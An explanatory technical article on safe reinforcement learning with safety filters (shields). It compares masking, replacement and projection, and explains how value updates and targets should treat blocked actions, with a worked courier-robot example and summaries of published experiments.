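# Updating action values when a safety filter blocks an action

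## What does a safety filter change in one learning step?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use it for robots, vehicles and other systems in which some of the trials could do damage. To prevent this, a safety filter checks each action before execution and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Many papers call the filter a shield or a safeguard. It protects the system both during and after training, but it complicates learning. When the filter blocks an action, the environment receives a different action from the one the agent chose, and the agent must still update its estimates of how good each action is. Researchers have proposed several rules for this update. Under some of these rules, the agent keeps proposing actions that the filter will block, or makes plans that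 depend on them.

### Rewards, values and updates

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a reward r, which is a single number, and a next state s′. Both depend only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) calls one such step a transition and writes it as the tuple (s, a, r, s′). Many tasks come in episodes, such as one game or one delivery. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which it receives no more reward.

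A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a good policy is one with a high expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to an agent that needs 17. Discounting therefore favors reaching the reward in fewer steps.

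The action value, Q(s,a), is the estimated discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The agent can store these values in a table with one entry for each state-action pair, or use a neural network to estimate them in large problems. If the values are good, the agent can simply take the action with the highest value in each state. During training it also takes a random action now and then, because it cannot learn about actions it never tries.

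The entries start out as guesses, and the agent corrects them one transition at a time. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, makes this correction:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state s′, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The entry moves toward r + γ max Q(s′,a′), called the update target, which adds an estimate of future rewards to the reward the agent just received. If s′ is terminal, that estimate is zero. For example, if an action always gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode, and α is one half, an entry that starts at 0 moves to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and continues toward 4.

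Sarsa, an older relative of the same family in spirit if not in date, changes one term:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

In this formula, a′ is the action the agent chooses in the next state, whether or not it is the best one. The name SARSA comes from the five items the update uses: s, a, r, s′, a′.

Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random exploration. Q-learning is off-policy, so it estimates the value of the best policy while the agent follows another. In a standard gridworld exercise, the agent must walk from one corner to another beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −100 for falling off. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge, and an agent that still explores at random sometimes falls. Sarsa learns a longer route further from the cliff because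 its targets include the exploratory missteps. So even without a filter, an agent can learn values for behaviour that differs from its own.

Actor-critic methods have two components: an actor, which is the policy and is usually a neural network, and a critic, which estimates values. Training shifts the actor toward actions with high estimated values. These methods are common when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor torques, because the agent can't compare the values of all possible actions one by one.

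### Where the filter sits

A filter needs a rule for which actions to allow in each state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines this rule as a function that returns 1 if it can verify the action as safe and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a harmless action, but it never passes a dangerous one, provided that the model behind it covers the real system. Other filters allow a little risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes filters that block an action only when the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps exceeds a threshold.

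The check often looks several steps ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres may flow in each second while nothing flows out. Their filter therefore stops the agent from opening the valve whenever the level is above 93 litres. At 95 litres, opening the valve would do no harm in the first second, but the tank could overflow before the agent was able to close it.

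Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by what happens to a blocked action, and their three categories have become common vocabulary.

With masking, the filter removes blocked actions from the list before the agent chooses, so every action the agent proposes is allowed. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that this is easy to set up because popular algorithms such as deep Q-learning and Proximal Policy Optimization have masked versions. However, the filter must find a reasonably complete set of allowed actions at every step. If it can verify only one or two in time, the agent has almost nothing to explore.

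In replacement, the filter acts after the agent proposes an action. If the filter blocks that action, an allowed one goes to the environment instead. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the two usual sources of the replacement action as a fallback controller and repeated sampling until a safe action is found. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a third, in which the agent ranks actions and the filter executes the highest-ranked one it allows.

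Projection also acts after the agent proposes an action, but it chooses the allowed action nearest to the proposal. A proposal to steer 30 degrees might become 22 degrees if 22 is the limit. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, so it works for continuous controls but usually not for a list of unrelated options.

The three methods produce different behaviour from the same policy. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.5 to a blocked action and 0.3 and 0.2 to two allowed ones. Masking rescales the probabilities of the allowed actions to 0.6 and 0.4. A filter that replaces the blocked action with a random allowed one gives 0.55 and 0.45. A fallback controller that always picks the second allowed action gives 0.3 and 0.7. Under replacement and projection, the actions that reach the environment no longer follow the agent's own policy. Krasowski and colleagues note that this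 may cause problems for on-policy algorithms, which rely on data from the policy they are improving.

### Two actions, one reward

An ordinary transition contains one action. When a filter corrects the agent, the transition contains both the proposed action, which the policy chose, and the executed action, which reached the environment. It still contains only one state, one reward and one next state. The reward and next state result from the executed action, because the environment never received the proposed one. Krasowski and colleagues state this explicitly for every variant of learning they consider.

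The update formulas above don't account for a second action, so the algorithm's designer has to make two decisions that they leave implicit.

The first question is which action's value to update. The reward came from the executed action, which is a reason to update its value. But the policy chose the proposed action, and if that action's value never changes, the agent may learn nothing about what happens when it proposes it. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a filter placed after the agent can break the association between an action and its reward. There are several competing rules for crediting actions.

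*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways to model the filter, and they give the value of a blocked action different meanings. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the value of a blocked action is the value of whatever the filter does in response. The resulting decision problem is the filtered MDP, which Koenighofer and colleagues observe is a proper MDP as long as the filter's corrections stay fixed over time. The other treats the filter as part of the policy and leaves the original environment unchanged. The blocked action then keeps the value it would have if someone executed it, although the combined policy never takes it.

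The second decision is which next-state entry to use in the target. Q-learning uses the largest, but some entries may belong to actions that the filter would block. The algorithm can include those entries when it takes the maximum or exclude them; restricted targets exclude them. In Sarsa, the filter may also replace the proposed next action, so the target can use the entry for either the proposal or the replacement.

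When the actions form a discrete list, masking lets the agent propose only actions that the filter allows. The proposed and executed actions are then the same, so there is only one entry to update. However, if an implementation applies the mask when the agent acts but not when it computes the target, the target can still include the entry of an action that the mask will hide one step later.

### A problem with two states

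A small example makes these choices concrete. A courier robot starts in state S, where it can take the road or go to the edge of a ravine. "Road" gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. "Edge" gives a reward of 0 and leads to state E, where the robot can walk down or try to jump across. "Walk" gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. "Jump" would give a reward of 10 and end the episode, but the filter blocks it and executes "walk" instead. The discount factor is 0.9.

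| State | Proposed action | Executed action | Reward | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | road | road | 4 | end |
| S | edge | edge | 0 | E |
| E | walk | walk | 2 | end |
| E | jump | walk | 2 | end |

With the filter in place, the agent can obtain at most 2 in E, whatever it proposes. From S, that reward is one step further away, so the route through E is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The road is worth 4, so the best filtered return from S is 4, and an agent that has correctly learned its situation takes the road.

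Without the filter, "jump" would be available and the route through E would be worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best plan would be to go to the edge and jump.

The filtered and unfiltered values conflict in this problem because the reward does not count the harm that the filter prevents. The 10 for jumping leaves out the chance that the robot smashes itself in the ravine. Leaving such harm to the filter is realistic. Koenighofer and colleagues list it as an advantage of filters that the reward can be simpler when the filter already enforces part of the objective. But in their own demonstrations with a delivery drone, the reward includes a penalty for violating safety. If the designer of the courier robot subtracted 20 for the expected damage, "jump" would be worth −10, and an agent with accurate values would avoid it with or without a filter.

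Suppose the agent is in state E and proposes "jump", but the filter executes "walk". The reward is 2 and the episode ends, so the target is 2. If the algorithm updates Q(E,walk), that entry correctly moves toward 2 and Q(E,jump) stays the same. If it updates Q(E,jump) instead, that entry moves toward 2, which is the right value for proposing "jump" under the filter but the wrong value for actually jumping.

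In the second step, the agent is in S and executes "edge", which the filter allows. The reward is 0 and the next state is E. Suppose the table holds 2 for "walk" and 10 for "jump" in E, perhaps because the agent trained before the filter was installed. A target that counts only allowed actions is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while a target that counts both actions is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The second target is inflated by the value of a next action that the filter would block. Since the road is worth only 4 in S, the inflated target changes the agent's preference there from the road to "edge".

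### Two senses of bias toward unfiltered behaviour

Unfiltered behaviour is what the learned policy would do if its proposed actions went to the environment unchecked. Calling an agent "biased" toward this behaviour can refer to two faults with different symptoms.

The agent continues to propose blocked actions. In E, it proposes "jump", and the filter makes it walk. With this filter, the agent loses no reward while the filter works, because the replacement happens to be the best allowed action. If E also had an allowed action with a reward of 3, each proposal of "jump" would lose the agent 1 in reward. The more serious consequence comes when the filter fails or someone removes it, because the agent will then execute whatever it proposes next.

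In the other sense, the agent chooses allowed actions because they seem to lead to a blocked one. From S, it moves to the edge, which the filter allows, in order to make a jump that the filter will always block. This reduces the agent's reward even when the filter works perfectly. The agent ends up walking and collects a discounted return of 1.8, when it could have collected 4.

Either fault can occur alone. For example, a Q-learning agent whose targets count every action might have its entry for "jump" fixed at some leftover value x while its other entries settle. It then prefers "jump" in E whenever x is above 2, but prefers "edge" in S only when 0.9x is above 4, which means x is above roughly 4.44. At x = 3, the agent values the edge at 2.7 and correctly takes the road, but it wrongly proposes "jump" when exploration brings it to E.

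In the reverse case, the mask applies to the agent's choices but not to its targets, and x is 10. The agent can no longer propose "jump", but it still values the edge at 9, so it goes there in every episode in which it acts on its values, and then walks. It loses 2.2 each time, although the intervention rate, the share of steps in which the filter changes the proposed action, is zero.

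## Which action should the update credit?

A transition (s, a, r, s′) holds only one action, so when the filter replaces an action, the learning algorithm must store the proposed action, the executed one, or both in separate transitions.

### Four ways to record a corrected step

Krasowski and colleagues sort existing methods into four variants. The simplest, "naive", records the proposed action with the reward from the replacement action that was executed. "Adaption penalty" does the same but subtracts a penalty from the reward. "Safe action" records the replacement action and its reward. "Both" stores two records for each corrected step, one pairing the proposed action with the penalised reward and the other pairing the replacement action with the unpenalised reward.

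The table shows what each variant stores when the courier robot proposes "jump" in E and the filter makes it walk. The penalty is 1.

| Credited action | Stored record | Q(E,jump) | Q(E,walk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | (E, jump, 2, end) | approaches 2 | unchanged |
| Proposed, with penalty | (E, jump, 1, end) | approaches 1 | unchanged |
| Executed | (E, walk, 2, end) | keeps its initial value | approaches 2 |
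| Both | (E, jump, 1, end) and (E, walk, 2, end) | approaches 1 | approaches 2 |

The episode ends after this step, so the update target is the recorded reward. Suppose the entry for "jump" starts at 10, left over from training without a filter, and the step size is one half. If the proposed action gets full credit, the entry falls to 6, 4 and 3 over three proposals. With the penalty, it falls to 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125. If only the executed action gets credit, the entry is still 10 after a thousand proposals.

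The entry for "walk" matters too. Suppose it starts at 0 and the algorithm credits only proposals. The robot can then walk a hundred times in E without learning that walking is worth 2, because the algorithm records each walk as a jump. Even with the penalty, "jump" falls only to 1, which is still above 0, so the agent keeps proposing it until random exploration makes it propose "walk". Storing both records avoids this because each corrected step updates both entries.

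Researchers have not settled on one variant. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists a variant for thirteen of the general-purpose replacement and projection methods it covers. Six credit the proposed action and add a penalty, five credit the proposed action without a penalty, two credit the executed action, and none credits both. Crediting the proposed action with a penalty did best in the survey's own benchmark.

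### What a blocked action is worth

If the update credits the proposed action without a penalty, it treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns the values of the filtered MDP. In that MDP, the value of a blocked action follows directly from the values of the allowed actions.

Let p(b|s) be the probability that the filter executes the allowed action b after it blocks a proposal in state s. Let T(s′|s,b) be the probability that b then leads to s′, and let V(s′) be the value of that next state. Krasowski and colleagues show that a blocked proposal inherits the average reward and the average transition probabilities of its replacements. Its value is therefore

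Q(s,a) = Σ_b p(b|s) r(s,b) + γ Σ_s′ Σ_b p(b|s) T(s′|s,b) V(s′)

Both terms contain a sum over b, so they can be grouped by replacement action:

Q(s,a) = Σ_b p(b|s) [ r(s,b) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,b) V(s′) ]

The expression in brackets is the value of the allowed action b, which leaves

Q(s,a) = Σ_b p(b|s) Q(s,b)

A blocked action's value is the average of the allowed actions' values, weighted by how often the filter picks each one. If the filter always picks the same replacement, the blocked action has that replacement's value. If the filter picks each allowed action with equal probability, the blocked action's value is the plain average.

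An average cannot exceed its largest member, so a blocked action is never worth more than the best allowed one. Their values are equal only if the filter always chooses a best allowed action. In the courier problem, "walk" is the only allowed action in E, so the value of "jump" must also end up at 2.

If state E also has an allowed footbridge with a reward of 3, the value of "jump" depends on which action the filter executes instead. If the filter still executes "walk", "jump" is worth 2 and the agent learns to propose the bridge. If the filter chooses randomly between the two allowed actions, "jump" is worth 2.5 and the agent still prefers the bridge. But if the filter always executes the bridge, "jump" is worth 3 and the agent has no reason to prefer the bridge over "jump". Better replacements therefore give the agent less reason to stop proposing blocked actions.

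Such a filter is easy to build. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q-learning and replaces a blocked action with the allowed action that has the highest value in the agent's own table. If the update credits the proposed action with this filter in place, the tie appears once the agent has correctly identified the best allowed action. The agent's choice then depends on how the program breaks ties or on small errors in the table, and it may propose "jump" half the time.

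If the replacement action depends only on the state, the formula gives all blocked actions in that state the same value, whether they would scratch the robot or destroy it. The agent can't learn from these values which blocked action is more dangerous.

A penalty lowers the value of every blocked action by the amount of the penalty. Even a small penalty breaks the tie in an exact table, although estimation errors can hide a small difference.

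### When only the executed action gets credit

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic learn from the executed action, not only from the unsafe proposed action. Storing both actions is consistent with this advice.

If the algorithm stores only the executed action, nothing corrects the value of a blocked one. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent that overestimates an action tends to try it, receive less reward than expected, and lower its value. With a filter, the agent proposes the overestimated action, but the environment receives a different one, and the update changes the value of that other action. The overestimate remains, so the agent proposes the same action next time.

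How much harm this does depends on the initial values. If "jump" starts at 0, a single walk raises the entry for "walk" above it, and the agent stops proposing "jump" except when it explores. If "jump" starts at 10, the agent proposes it forever. Starting every entry at 0 can also fail. If each step gives a reward of -1, the values of allowed actions become negative as the agent learns, and a blocked action that stays at 0 then looks like the best choice in the state.

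A neural network has no separate entry for each action, so updates for other states and actions also shift its estimate for the blocked action. The designer therefore cannot set that estimate to a low number and rely on it to stay there.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) designed Recovery RL around this problem. Their agent has a task policy, which pursues only the reward, and a recovery policy, which takes over when a learned critic estimates that the risk of a violation is too high. They argue that a task policy trained on executed actions may keep proposing the same unsafe actions, because its training data never link a proposal to its outcome. They therefore relabel the data so that the task policy trains on its own proposed action, paired with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced.

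The same step also goes into a second dataset, but with the executed action. The recovery policy and the risk critic train on that dataset because they have to learn what the executed actions lead to. One system can therefore credit different actions for different purposes.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the relabelling by removing it in a simulated task in which a robot arm must pull out a red block without toppling the others. Without it, the agent rarely completed the task. The task policy used soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, so recording the executed action can fail even with the kind of algorithm that suits it best. However, the comparison covers only one task and does not include storing both actions.

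### On-policy and off-policy learning

Krasowski and colleagues consider recording the executed action a better fit for off-policy methods and recording the proposed action a better fit for on-policy ones, because the two kinds of method make different assumptions about their data.

Q-learning estimates Q(s,a) from examples of what happens after action a in state s. It makes no difference whether the agent, the filter or a human chose the action. A record of the robot walking in E is a valid example for "walk", even if the agent proposed "jump".

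A record that credits the executed action also stays valid if someone changes the filter. A record that credits "jump" with 2 is correct only as long as the filter replaces "jump" with "walk". This matters for off-policy algorithms that reuse past transitions stored in a replay buffer, because if the filter changes during training, the buffer may contain proposals whose recorded outcomes are out of date.

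On-policy methods assume that the actions in the data come from the current policy. Many of them adjust the policy directly by following the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) G_t ]

Here J is the policy's expected return, π(a_t|s_t) is the probability that the policy chooses action a_t in state s_t, and G_t is the return that follows. The update makes actions with high returns more likely. The average E is over actions drawn from π, so the formula is wrong if the actions come from another source.

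A small calculation shows the error. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use an example with four actions. The policy gives each action a score and converts the scores to probabilities. All scores are equal, so each action has probability 0.25, and every action gives a return of 1. When the policy draws an action, the gradient raises that action's score by 0.75 and lowers each of the other three by 0.25. Over many draws, the average change to each score is

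0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0

This is correct, since no action is better than another.

Suppose a filter blocks one of the four actions, and the three allowed actions are each executed a third of the time. If the algorithm applies the same formula to the executed actions, the blocked action's score falls by 0.25 at every step. Each allowed action's score rises on average by 1/3 × 0.75 − 2/3 × 0.25, or about 0.08. The policy drifts away from the blocked action even though no difference in returns justifies this.

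The direction of that drift depends on the sign of the returns. If every action gave a return of −1 instead, all the changes would reverse, and the policy would drift toward the blocked action. Practical algorithms usually subtract an estimate of the average return before applying the update. This reduces the drift, but only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

Huang and Ontañón tested this kind of mismatch with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular on-policy algorithm, using an agent that harvested resources in a simplified real-time strategy game. The blocked actions were invalid under the game's rules, not dangerous, but the mathematics is the same. One version of the agent drew actions from the masked policy and used the masked probabilities in the gradient. Huang and Ontañón prove that this gives a correct policy gradient, because the mask is one more differentiable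 step in calculating the probabilities. The other version also drew actions from the masked policy but computed the gradient as if there were no mask.

On the largest map, the mismatched version needed 49% of the training steps to solve the task, and the correct version needed 18%. On the smallest map, the figures were 12% and 9%. The mismatch also produced a much larger KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. PPO is designed to keep this divergence small between successive policies. The mismatched agents still learned to harvest nearly everything, so in this game the error slowed learning but didn't prevent it.

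A filter that acts after the policy proposes an action creates the same mismatch if an on-policy algorithm credits the executed action. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, crediting the executed action clearly hurt PPO. Crediting the proposed action removes the mismatch because the recorded actions then come from the policy. The filter's corrections become part of the environment's response, so the gradient formula applies unchanged to the filtered MDP.

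### Updating several actions at once

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed updating the values of more than one action. Their agent always updates the executed action with the real reward, and they offer two options for the blocked action.

One option is to give the blocked action a negative reward as punishment. This is close to the "both" variant, except that the punishment replaces the real reward. With a punishment of −1, Q(E,jump) approaches −1, whereas subtracting a penalty of 1 from the real reward makes Q(E,jump) approach 1.

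The other option gives the blocked action the same reward as the executed one. The four-way classification omits this combination, since it pairs an update to the executed action only with a penalty for the proposed one. In the courier problem, the values of "jump" and "walk" both approach 2. The agent learns the value of walking from every corrected step, but the two actions remain tied.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept the tie because the filter always replaces an unsafe proposal with a safe action. In their view, an optimal policy may therefore include unsafe proposals, and the agent never has to learn to avoid them. They also warn that the punishment does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions, so the filter must stay in place after training under either option.

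Both options extend to the ranked proposals described earlier, where the filter executes the first action it allows. Suppose state E had another blocked action, "slide", and the agent submitted the ranking "jump", "slide", "walk". The filter would block the first two and execute "walk", and the agent could update all three entries after a single step. If the filter blocks every action in a ranking, it executes an allowed action from outside the ranking, so a ranking of three gives four updates.

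The ranking also changes which action replaces a blocked one. With a single proposal, the filter executes an arbitrary allowed action that its designers fixed in advance, whereas with a ranking it usually executes the agent's favourite among the allowed actions. By the averaging result above, this makes a tie more likely when the blocked actions share the reward.

### The experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues

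Alshiekh and colleagues tested their filters in four settings, beginning with two grid worlds. In these, a robot that could move in four directions had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. It received a reward for completing the sequence and a penalty for violating a safety rule. The robot used Q-learning with a table of values.

The 9×9 grid contained walls and four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The comparison included an ordinary unfiltered agent, an unfiltered agent with large penalties for unsafe actions, and a filtered agent that ranked three actions and received penalties for corrected ones. The filtered agent learned fastest. It and the ordinary unfiltered agent reached the maximum reward, but the unfiltered agent with large penalties did not.

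In the 15×9 grid, the robot had to avoid walls and an opponent that circled the centre. The researchers compared filtered agents that submitted one action or three, with and without penalties. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path. The other agents settled on longer or otherwise worse routes.

Only this experiment directly compares ways of crediting a blocked action, and its evidence is limited. Ranking three of the four possible moves gives the agent both more updates per step and nearly full control over the replacement, and either could explain the advantage over a single proposal. The result for penalties did not carry over to the 9×9 grid, where the penalised agent reached the maximum reward. The paper does not report the number of repeated runs, so the differences could partly reflect chance.

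The driving experiment used a simulated car that had to circle a block clockwise without hitting a wall. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network trained with Q-learning, and it chose among eight headings. The filter's input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. With the filter and no punishment for blocked actions, the car never crashed and the agent learned faster than an agent with no filter. Without the filter, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

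In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steered a submarine that collects divers. The filter made it surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without a diver while it still had enough oxygen. The researchers treated the learning algorithm as a black box and changed only the actions that broke these rules. The filter prevented all violations and left game performance about the same. An algorithm that gets no information about the corrections would normally record the actions it proposed, so this experiment shows that such records need not harm performance. It does not show whether recording something else would have worked better.

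The last experiment used the hot water tank described earlier. The agent had to keep energy use low while the filter prevented the tank from overflowing or running dry. Q-learning and Sarsa both reached an optimal policy with and without the filter, but much sooner with it. As in the driving experiment, the comparison supports using a filter during training but does not settle which action the update should credit.

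### Setting the blocked value to zero

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proposes a newer way to update both actions. Its filter can learn during training which actions are dangerous, so early on it may let through an unsafe action that earns a high reward. The agent then assigns that action a high value when the filter starts to block it. If nothing lowers the value, the agent may keep proposing the action.

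Their algorithm moves the value of the blocked action toward 0 and gives the executed action an ordinary Q-learning update. If "jump" starts at 10 and the step size is one half, three blocked proposals lower it to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. That is below the value of walking, which is 2, so the agent stops preferring to jump.

Goodall and Belardinelli argue that the relabelling used by Thananjeyan and colleagues does not solve this problem. For a table of values, they are only partly right. Relabelling also lowers the entry for "jump" from 10, but only to 2, where it ties with "walk". The newer rule lowers the entry further, which breaks the tie. Its advantage in practice is harder to judge, because the experiments compare complete methods that also differ in how they decide which actions to block.

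Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this rule leads to the optimal values under the filter's restrictions if no reward is negative. Zero is then the lowest possible value, so a blocked action can't look better than an allowed one. If walking in E gave a reward of −2, the rule would give "walk" a value of −2 and "jump" a value of 0, and the agent would prefer to jump. A task with negative rewards therefore needs a target for blocked actions that is below the value of every allowed action.

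## Which next actions should the update target count?

The algorithm must choose which entry to update and compute the target value that the entry moves toward. In Q-learning, this target is inflated if the highest action value in the next state belongs to an action the filter would block.

### The size of the error

Let A(s′) be the set of actions that the filter allows in the next state s′. A single target is inflated by

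γ [ max_{all a′} Q(s′,a′) − max_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} Q(s′,a′) ]

The inflation is zero when an allowed action has the highest value, and it is never negative, because removing options cannot raise a maximum. If the table holds 10 for "jump", which is blocked, and 2 for "walk", which is allowed, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the inflation is 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2.

Suppose the algorithm updates only the entries for executed actions, and the entries for "road" and "walk" have already reached 4 and 2. The starting value of "jump" then determines what the courier robot does in S.

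| Q(E,jump) at the start | Q(S,edge) approaches | Choice in S | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | road | 4 |
| 3 | 2.7 | road | 4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | edge | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9 | edge | 1.8 |

In the last row, the robot takes the worse route after just one exploratory visit. If Q(S,edge) starts at 0 and the step size is one half, that visit raises it to 4.5, which is higher than the road's value.

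More training under the filter does not help, because Q(E,jump) never changes and Q(S,edge) settles at 9. Every entry the algorithm updates then equals its target, so the training error falls to zero even though the robot keeps choosing the worse route.

The inflation also spreads to earlier states. Suppose a corridor leads to S in one step with no reward. Entering S is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, but the inflated table gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. When γ is close to 1, discounting shrinks these errors slowly. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of an error can remain after 100 steps.

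If the algorithm credits proposed actions and the agent can propose "jump", the inflation is temporary, because each blocked proposal pulls Q(E,jump) toward 2. Masking removes this correction because it prevents the agent from proposing "jump".

The entry of 10 may be accurate. If the robot trained before the filter was in place, it jumped and received 10. The unrestricted maximum then correctly estimates what the agent could earn without the filter, which is sometimes what a designer wants, but it is the wrong value for an agent that has to plan with the filter in place.

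### High values for untried actions

In a table, this fault occurs only when an entry is old or badly chosen. A neural network can also assign a high value to an action that the agent has never executed in that state.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how this can happen with discrete actions. The network commonly has a separate output for each action, so what it learns about an action in one state carries over mainly to the same action in other states. Suppose the courier robot also meets shallow ditches, where the filter allows jumping and a jump earns 10. The network may then give "jump" a value near 10 at the ravine too, because the two places look alike. The filter stops the robot from jumping at the ravine, which is the only experience that would correct this estimate.

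Taking a maximum makes the problem worse, because it tends to select estimates that are too high. If two actions are both worth 2 and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher estimate averages 2.5.

This problem also occurs in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the maximum can select an action that the dataset never contains at s′, and the error in that action's value then spreads to other estimates. A filtered agent does collect new data, but those data never include the blocked actions either.

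With continuous actions, the data often lacks the most extreme actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares the actions in several standard robotics datasets with the actions a trained network rates highest. The recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum possible size. The highest-rated actions were almost always at the edge of the possible range, where the network had no data. A filter that blocks hard steering or high torque leaves a similar gap, though these datasets did not come from filtered agents.

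### Taking the maximum over allowed actions

The direct remedy is to leave blocked actions out of the maximum:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Krasowski and colleagues give this target for deep Q-learning with masking. It corrects values that are already inflated. If Q(S,edge) is 9 and the step size is one half, the first visit to the edge lowers it to 5.4 and the second lowers it to 3.6. The robot now prefers the road, even though Q(E,jump) is still 10.

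The restricted update has a precise long-run result. Let B be the operation that replaces the value of every allowed action with its expected target:

(BQ)(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} Q(s′,a′) ]

This is the ordinary Bellman operator, except that the maximum is over allowed actions instead of all actions. If two tables' entries for allowed actions differ by at most d, then their highest allowed values in any next state also differ by at most d. B adds the same rewards to both tables and multiplies the next-state values by γ, so the new tables differ by at most γd. Each further application of B multiplies this bound by γ again.

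An operation that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 is called a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, applying B leaves exactly one table unchanged, and applying it repeatedly converges to that table from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, an initial difference of 10 falls to about 0.05 after 50 applications.

In this final table, called the fixed point, the value of each allowed action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best allowed next action. These are the optimal values for the decision problem without the blocked actions. For the courier robot, they are 4 for "road", 2 for "walk" and 1.8 for "edge".

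The ordinary and restricted Bellman operators are both contractions, but ordinary Q-learning needs updates for every action to reach its fixed point. Under a filter, blocked actions may get no updates, and their frozen values then influence all the others. The restricted operator never uses those values, so it doesn't matter how they were initialized.

### The operator behind RECREG

Goodall and Belardinelli use a variant of this operator in RECREG, their method that moves the values of blocked actions toward 0, and prove that it converges. The operator returns 0 for a blocked action and otherwise uses the ordinary target, with a maximum over all next actions. In the contraction proof, both tables receive 0 if the action is blocked, so their difference is 0. If the action is allowed, the difference shrinks by a factor of γ, as before.

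The update is still a contraction when some rewards are negative, but its fixed point can again overestimate action values. Suppose walking gives −2 and the road gives −1. The blocked action "jump" has value 0, so the target for "edge" is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the robot prefers the edge to the road. It then has to walk, for a discounted return of −1.8 instead of −1. The zero treats "jump" as a way to end the task without penalty, although the robot cannot take that action. The explicit restriction to allowed actions gives the correct target, −1.8 in this example, whatever the sign of the rewards.

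The operator sets the values of all blocked actions to 0 at once, but during training the learning algorithm lowers a blocked action's value only when the agent proposes that action. Until then, a high starting value can still inflate targets.

RECREG decides what to block by training a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The filter estimates this probability assuming the agent takes its proposed action and the backup policy then takes over. It allows the action if the probability is below a threshold for that step. The filter can calculate the risk from known transition probabilities, estimate those probabilities from past visits, or learn the risk directly without a model.

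While the filter is still learning, the set of allowed actions changes, so the agent cannot approach the fixed point of a single operator. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that the values nevertheless converge to the same result, because the set settles as the backup policy improves. Their theorem requires suitably shrinking step sizes and assumes that any excessive risk becomes visible within a finite number of steps.

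The version of RECREG that knows the transition probabilities earned more reward than ProbShield, another filter with formal guarantees, in all four small tasks tested, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in ColourBombV2. The paper attributes the advantage to ProbShield's larger and more complicated set of actions, so these results give little evidence about which next actions the update target should count.

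### Restricting the choice or the target

Many programs apply the filter only when the agent selects an action and leave the update target unchanged. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) calls this safe policy extraction and proves that it can miss the best allowed policy.

Their counterexample has the same structure as the courier problem. One route offers a return of 3 through an unsafe state or 1 through a safe one, and the other route safely gives 2. An agent trained without restrictions heads for the 3. If a filter restricts only the agent's choices and not the update target, the agent still takes the first route, but the filter blocks the unsafe state and the agent gets 1. With the restricted target, the agent learns that the first route is worth only 1, so it takes the other route and gets 2.

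They then added more distracting routes and compared the restricted target with an infinite penalty for entering an unsafe state. Both approaches can find the best safe route in this problem, but learning with the restricted target took 25% fewer samples with one distracting route and up to 90% fewer with ten. The restriction rules out the unsafe routes immediately, whereas an agent that relies on penalties has to discover each one.

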